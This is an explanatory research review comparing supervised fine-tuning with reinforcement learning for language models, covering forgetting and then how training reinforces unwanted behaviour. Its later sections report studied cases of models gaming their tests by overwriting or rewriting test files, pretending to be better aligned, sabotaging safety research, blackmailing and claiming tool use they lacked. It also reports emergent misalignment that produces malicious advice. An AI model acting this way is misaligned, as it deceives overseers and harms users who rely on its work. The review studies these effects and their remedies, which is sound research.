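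Self-distillation is also useful when the demonstrations omit the reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, scored 31.2% on medical questions. SFT on answers without reasoning lowered its score to 23.5% and shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. Self-distillation instead raised the score to 43.7%, with responses of about 4,200 tokens.

The teacher is only as good as the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On chemistry, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. It needs about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and takes four times as long. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher with a text in its prompt. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly removes these phrases. *iSDFT*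 (2026) attributes such side effects to training the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, instead of using the teacher only as a direction to move in.

### Moving the data closer to the model

SFT could instead use a fixed dataset whose responses are more like the model's own. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, take these responses from an earlier training run. They run ordinary SFT, save ten checkpoints along the way, and have each checkpoint answer every training prompt. Then they train the initial model on a mixture of 75% checkpoint responses and 25% original demonstrations. They don't use a reward or answer checker to select among the checkpoint responses.

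The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. MATH is a training task, while ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) measure forgetting.

| | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| SFT | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| Self-SFT | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| SFT on the last checkpoint's responses | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
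| Mixture of ten checkpoints | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 |

The mixture came close to GRPO on all three tests. Khan and colleagues argue that it works because some of the responses are always near what the student would currently write. But neither the initial model's responses nor the last checkpoint's prevented forgetting on their own, and a random mixture doesn't present the responses in checkpoint order. Variety is another possible cause, since ten checkpoints provide up to ten different responses to each prompt. Training on ten responses per prompt from a single checkpoint would test this.

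Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, rewrite each demonstration in the model's own words instead. The ideal rewritten dataset would come from the initial model conditioned on reaching an equivalent answer, which is the same rule as conditioning on correctness. When the model almost never reaches that answer unaided, sampling until it succeeds would take too long, so they approximate the rule in steps:

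1. The model reads the question and the expert solution, and writes the next 32 tokens of its own version.
2. It picks a random position in what it has written so far and rewrites everything after that point.
3. It keeps the rewrite if the initial model, without the expert solution in its prompt, finds the new text more probable than the old.
4. It repeats the second and third steps ten times, then moves on to the next 32 tokens.

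The exact algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings sampling, would sometimes accept a less probable rewrite, which preserves the proportions among good responses. Leaving this out saves compute but favours the most probable wording. In the four-response example, the shortcut would eventually settle on A instead of keeping A and B at 10 to 1. Even with this shortcut, rewriting one response of the researchers' maximum length, 1,856 tokens, takes about 269,000 tokens of generation by their formula, although the developer has to do this only once.

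Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average over five old benchmarks.

| | Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | Medical, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 34.3 / 59.7 | 32.8 / 60.1 | 35.3 / 59.7 |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 61.8 / 52.0 | 56.7 / 59.0 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| SFT after a single rewrite | 61.3 / 55.8 | 56.3 / 60.4 | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 59.7 / 60.0 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
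| SFT after repeated rewriting | 66.0 / 58.6 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

Repeated rewriting had the highest average on the old benchmarks in every column, but models learned more with self-distillation in two of the three. On medical questions, the general-knowledge score (MMLU) fell from 68.7% to 52.3% after repeated rewriting but only to 61.4% after plain SFT, a large loss that the average hides.

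On hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.5% after SFT on rewritten solutions and 45.7% after GRPO. The gap was much larger on MATH-500, where it scored 58.2% after SFT and 31.3% after GRPO. It's strange that the GRPO model did worse on MATH-500 than on the hard set, since MATH-500 also includes easier problems. Answer format may account for part of the SFT model's lead on MATH-500.

The best evidence that the training data's closeness to the model matters is a test in which Qwen trained on solutions that Karan and colleagues had rewritten for Olmo. Qwen scored 57.3% on chemistry, below the 61.8% it reached with the original demonstrations. More rounds of rewriting also brought the data closer to the initial model in KL divergence, and accuracy tended to rise as the rounds increased.

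### Retention from sparse hints

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of why self-distillation causes less forgetting than SFT. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan had extended their two-peak model to self-distillation by assuming how a demonstration shifts the teacher towards the new behaviour. Uemura and Suzuki instead derive the teacher from the content of a hint.

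They represent reasoning as a path through a graph whose states form clusters. Moves within a cluster, such as rearranging an equation, are easy, and moves between clusters are difficult. The hint lists only the difficult moves on a correct path, so self-distillation changes the model's choices only at the states where those moves begin, while SFT changes them at every state on the path. If an old task needs a different easy move at one of those states, SFT gradually removes the old path, but self-distillation preserves it.

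The proof relies on the strong assumption that related tasks never conflict at a difficult step, so they can conflict only at easy moves, which self-distillation doesn't change. The sparse hint also seems to contribute more to this result than the sampling does, since by the same logic SFT that ignored the loss on easy moves would preserve them too.

Because self-distillation leaves the easy moves alone, it keeps any mistakes the initial model makes on them, which SFT can correct.

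In a small test, Qwen3-1.7B learned algebra and then probability. It kept its algebra performance with self-distillation and lost much of it with SFT. The researchers gave hints only at states where the model had gone wrong and capped how far each hint could move the teacher, so the changes stayed local partly because of the set-up.

### Sampling without a reward

Self-distillation preserves old abilities without a reward, so a reward can't be necessary for that. To test whether it matters that the model being trained writes its own responses, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues kept the same teacher but had it write them instead. Training on the teacher's responses, either with SFT or by matching its probabilities, gave better tool-use accuracy than ordinary SFT but worse than self-distillation. The teacher was the same and no run used a reward, so the remaining difference came from which model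 wrote the responses. However, this comparison measured learning rather than forgetting, and the checkpoint mixture and the rewritten demonstrations both limited forgetting with fixed data. Sampling at every step therefore seems to be a reliable way to protect old abilities, but not the only one.

A reward still does something that these methods can't, which is to identify a good response that no demonstration or teacher would have suggested.

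### Can a teacher add what the student never samples?

A teacher can raise the probability of a token that the student has never sampled, but how fast depends on the loss. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.001 and its only alternative 0.999, while the teacher gives the rare token 0.9. The expected pushes on the rare token's logit are:

| Training signal | Push |
|---|---|
| RL that rewards only this token | +0.001 |
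| Reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher) | +0.009 |
| Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student) | +0.899 |
| SFT on this token | +0.999 |

With reverse KL, as in RL, the update depends on the student's own probability. Forward KL, calculated over all possible next tokens, is almost as strong as SFT, even though the student wrote the preceding text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL, and their appendix gives the reverse-KL update, but they report that forward KL worked best in practice.

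They also taught a model facts about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The teacher's prompt included an encyclopedia article and the answer to each question. Accuracy rose from 0% to 89% with self-distillation and to 80% with SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, accuracy was 98% with self-distillation and 80% with SFT.

This method may suit new facts because the student can already write the words that lead up to them. When asked about an earthquake, for example, it can write "The magnitude was" without help, and the teacher then gives the right number a higher probability. A new way of writing is harder to teach. The researchers had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first, perhaps because its short answers contain few places where the teacher would begin to reason.

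A teacher can also lead the student through several rare steps, such as the three 1% steps that gave RL a one-in-a-million chance of success. It can raise the probability of the first step straight away, then do the same for the second once the student takes the first regularly. This works only if the teacher would take those steps when continuing the student's text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* likewise finds that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that a teacher with higher scores doesn't help unless it has abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered.

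The student still has to reach the state where the new step belongs. Uemura and Suzuki prove that if it rarely does, the amount of self-distillation needed grows at least in proportion to how rare those visits are. The student can still score well from the usual starting point by taking other routes, yet fail when started from beyond that state.

SFT doesn't have this limit, because a demonstration supplies the rare step and trains the model on what comes next. Thinking Machines Lab uses SFT to make new tokens likely enough for the student to sample, and then on-policy distillation to choose among them.

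## How unwanted behaviours are reinforced

RL and SFT strengthen unwanted behaviours in the same way as wanted ones. RL can reinforce exploits, which are responses that earn reward through a flaw in the scoring. SFT can pass on traits of the demonstrations that went unnoticed during selection.

### An exploit that starts at 0.1%

Suppose a model answers a programming problem with an honest solution 20% of the time, an exploit 0.1% of the time and a failure otherwise. The reward is the share of tests passed. The honest solution has a small bug and passes 80% of the tests, while the exploit overwrites the test file and passes them all. In the model with a separate logit for each response, the expected RL push is +0.128 on the honest solution and +0.0008 on the exploit. The honest solution gets about 150 times the push, despite its lower reward, because it is 200 times as common.

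The exploit therefore becomes rarer at first. By the time plain policy gradient has raised the probability of the honest solution to 99%, the probability of the exploit has fallen to about 0.025%. The exploit would eventually become more likely than the honest solution, because it has the highest reward, but that would take hundreds of thousands of steps at a learning rate of 1.

GRPO's normalisation can make the exploit grow much sooner. The table shows the weights in three groups of 16 responses, each containing one exploit.

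| Other responses in the group | Exploit | Each honest solution | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest solutions, 12 failures | +2.12 | +1.59 | −0.57 |
| 15 honest solutions | +3.87 | −0.26 | – |
| 15 failures | +3.87 | – | −0.26 |

Once most solutions are honest, GRPO gives a rare exploit the largest possible weight and makes the honest solutions less likely. This happens even if the exploit's reward is only 0.01 higher than theirs. A small flaw in the reward can therefore have little effect early in training but a large effect later.

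An exploit such as overwriting the test file also has the advantage of working on every problem, whereas an honest solution usually works on only one. In a run the size of Cheng and colleagues', with 8,192 responses per step, an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of responses would appear about eight times in every step. In their theory, a rare but widely useful strategy can overtake a common one, and this kind of exploit is an extreme case.

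### Fewer than 200 bad demonstrations

SFT can teach a model an exploit that RL then makes common. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic game in which the model receives one file with the problem and another with the test. The model can earn the reward by solving the problem, or by changing the target number or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic independently, so they know which rewards the model earned by solving the original problem.

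When researchers trained eight chat models directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then added SFT before RL, using 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. After this SFT the models still almost never cheated, but RL raised the rate to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and ran the same RL, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This control shows that the increase in cheating came from the cheating solutions and not from SFT itself.

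Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after SFT on the same data.

The demonstrations also seem to have determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

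Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests did so by exploiting them, for example by copying expected answers into the code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3% before training to 38% after SFT and RL. The model had learned a different trick in the game, rewriting test files, so it had acquired something more general than that habit.

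A penalty for tampering with the files reduced cheating to below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. But the penalised exploit still received a higher reward than a failure, so in a group where every other response fails, GRPO gives it the same advantage of +3.87 with or without the penalty. A developer can avoid this by giving the exploit no more reward than a failure.

Another remedy is to make honest solutions more likely before RL starts. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that SFT on a wide range of skills reduced reward exploitation in later RL, apparently because the model could already do the tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report (2026) describes removing the exploits instead. During RL on software repairs, the agents sometimes installed a newer version of the program they were supposed to fix and read the solution there. Xiaomi had a separate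 agent search the training environments for such loopholes and closed the ones it found, repeating this until the agent could find no more.

### Traits that come with a good response

A response can deserve its reward and still contain something the developer doesn't want to reinforce. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case. OpenAI used RL to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality, and some of the responses it rewarded for playfulness mentioned goblins and gremlins. The reward for a response applies to all of its tokens, so these words became more common. OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI warns that reusing such outputs as demonstrations can reinforce the habit again.

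Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying example with SFT in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one wrong test each, so that only a program with a special case for that test could pass them all. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and 28% of its responses special-cased. They discarded those responses, checked the rest by hand, and kept 146 honest solutions. They then ran SFT on these solutions with the system prompt removed.

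After training, the model special-cased more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on similar data with the system prompt left in place made special-casing less common.

The model's reasoning in the honest solutions still showed the influence of the system prompt. The model mentioned the tests in half of the responses, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one test was wrong in 20%. In one response, it considered writing a workaround for the incorrect tests but then wrote a correct function.

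The weighting explains how this could outweigh 146 honest answers. On average, SFT pushes the model towards a choice by that choice's frequency in the data minus the model's current probability of making it. Suppose that, without the system prompt, the model states an intention to pass the tests 10% of the time and writes honest code 90% of the time. The intention appears in 32% of the data, so the push towards stating it is 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22. Honest code appears in all of the data, but the push towards it is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. A model that writes honest code only 40% of the time would get a push of 0.60 towards it. This fits the results Azarbal and colleagues got when they trained other models on the same data. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often special-cased before training.

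In all of these models, training without the system prompt led to more special-casing than training with it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the reasoning caused at least part of this effect, because an effect that depended only on hidden quirks of GPT-4o-mini shouldn't have carried over to other models. They didn't test this directly by training on the code alone. They also used only one kind of programming task, and they don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models exploit rewards.

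On-policy RL could have a milder version of the same effect, since rewarding an honest solution also reinforces any thoughts about cheating that preceded it. But RL would reinforce only thoughts the model produces under the training prompt, so it wouldn't transfer them from a different prompt.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they ran SFT on GPT-4o using about 6,000 programming requests paired with responses that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

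Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models gave such answers after SFT on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after SFT on correct ones. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when reading the data, had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

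For the RL experiments, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Emergent misalignment appeared again, even though the model received only scores and no demonstrations. They take this as a sign that training can easily produce general misbehaviour, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They also ran SFT and RL on versions of the models without safety training. Safety training made little difference to the amount of misalignment after SFT, but after RL the models without it were much more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. They hypothesise that the initial model's behaviour matters more for on-policy methods, as we would expect from the weighting.

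SFT doesn't always cause emergent misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on code showed even mild misalignment only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure, although 25% was enough when the bad examples were health advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that emergent misalignment appeared late in SFT, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping training earlier avoided it and kept 93% of the task performance on average.

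### When the model learns to exploit its reward

Developers don't normally reward bad advice on purpose, but they do use flawed rewards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit its programming environments during RL went on to misbehave elsewhere. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model still learns the exploit, but it misbehaves much less in other situations.

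Jose and Stastny replicated the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, and the prompt hinted at ways to get past them. An honest solution would fail such tests, so few responses other than the exploit could earn reward, as in the last row of the table of GRPO weights. The hints also removed most of the exploration needed to find the exploit. These choices make the experiment quick to run but a poor guide to how often models discover exploits unaided.

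Most runs reached an exploit rate of nearly 100% within 24 steps. Misalignment rose at the same time on tests that included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. It didn't rise in runs that never learned the exploit. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of those runs, but a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it.

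The model stopped changing once every response in a group used the exploit. Misalignment also levelled off in the runs where Jose and Stastny discuss this.

Unwanted behaviour does not always spread this broadly. Wang and colleagues tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned during RL to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to remove safety checks or claim to have used tools it didn't have. So learning to exploit a reward may make a model more deceptive without making it generally malicious.

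### Which method instils a behaviour more firmly?

None of these experiments can show whether SFT or RL makes an unwanted behaviour spread further or last longer. A fair test would train the same behaviour into two copies of one model, one by SFT and the other by RL, until both showed it equally often on the training task. It would then compare how often each copy showed the behaviour on other tasks, and how much further training it took to remove it.

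Wang and colleagues provide the closest comparison between SFT and RL. They studied the o3-mini model that learned to cheat through RL and a GPT-4o model trained with SFT on 6,000 examples of cheating on tests. Both models scored zero for malicious answers, and both became more willing to sabotage oversight and to pretend to have used tools. Only the GPT-4o model also became more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. But the models, the data and the amount of training all differed, so the choice of SFT or RL may not explain this difference.

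There is better evidence that developers can remove what SFT instils. After SFT on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of malicious answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the original habit outlasted the wider misalignment. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly found that later SFT on harmless data could erase a behaviour that SFT had instilled, while preserving the model's capabilities. Later SFT can also erase good behaviour.

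An exploit that a model uses almost every time may be difficult to remove with RL, whichever method instilled it. If the model uses the exploit 99.9% of the time, 98% of groups of 16 samples contain nothing else. Even if the developer corrects the reward, such a group produces no update because every sample gets the same reward. SFT on honest solutions would avoid this problem.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether SFT before RL could protect a model. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed exploiting rewards as a useful way to find flaws. The model then approved of reward exploits when asked, even under adversarial questioning. Yet after RL taught it to exploit rewards, it was more misaligned than the models that weren't trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the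 others.

Other documents, which linked reward exploits to consequentialist ethics, worked as intended: RL on exploitable problems then made the model's ethical reasoning more consequentialist. The researchers suggest that their documents could create a new association but not override an old one, such as an association from pretraining between cheating and bad character. These results come from one model and one environment, but they show that what a model says about a behaviour after SFT can be a poor predictor of how RL will affect it.

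### Existing characters or new strategies?

The broad effects of narrow training have revived the dispute over whether RL creates anything new. On one view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning selects among them. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on insecure code makes the model imitate that character more, including its other behaviours.

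Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and searched for features that had become more active after SFT on bad advice. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the models trained with RL also produced reasoning that named a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

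Later work supports the claim that these features exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant part of the model's activations before any misaligned version existed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The pretraining documents most closely connected to the features were often stories about villains and domination.

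The opposing view is that strong RL builds strategies that don't belong to any character. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online essay, accepts that SFT mostly selects among characters and that weak RL may do the same. Its main evidence that strong RL differs is that a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. The essay argues that the reasoning should still look human if RL only made the model more like one person it had learned to imitate.

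Unreadable reasoning is good evidence that RL can change how a model works in ways that imitation wouldn't predict. It is weaker evidence that the resulting strategy is new, because a model could express a familiar strategy in strange shorthand. The evidence for characters has a similar weakness, since most of it comes from SFT or short RL runs, where the essay's argument also predicts selection.

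Both accounts could apply to the same model. The reward could teach it a specific exploit, while the characters it already has determine how far the misbehaviour spreads. Inoculation prompting fits this, because it leaves the exploit in place but prevents most of the spread, perhaps by making the exploit something a helpful assistant would do. Researchers could test this by suppressing the persona features in a model that had learned an exploit through long RL. If the model stopped misbehaving elsewhere but kept using the exploit, the exploit wouldn't depend on the character.
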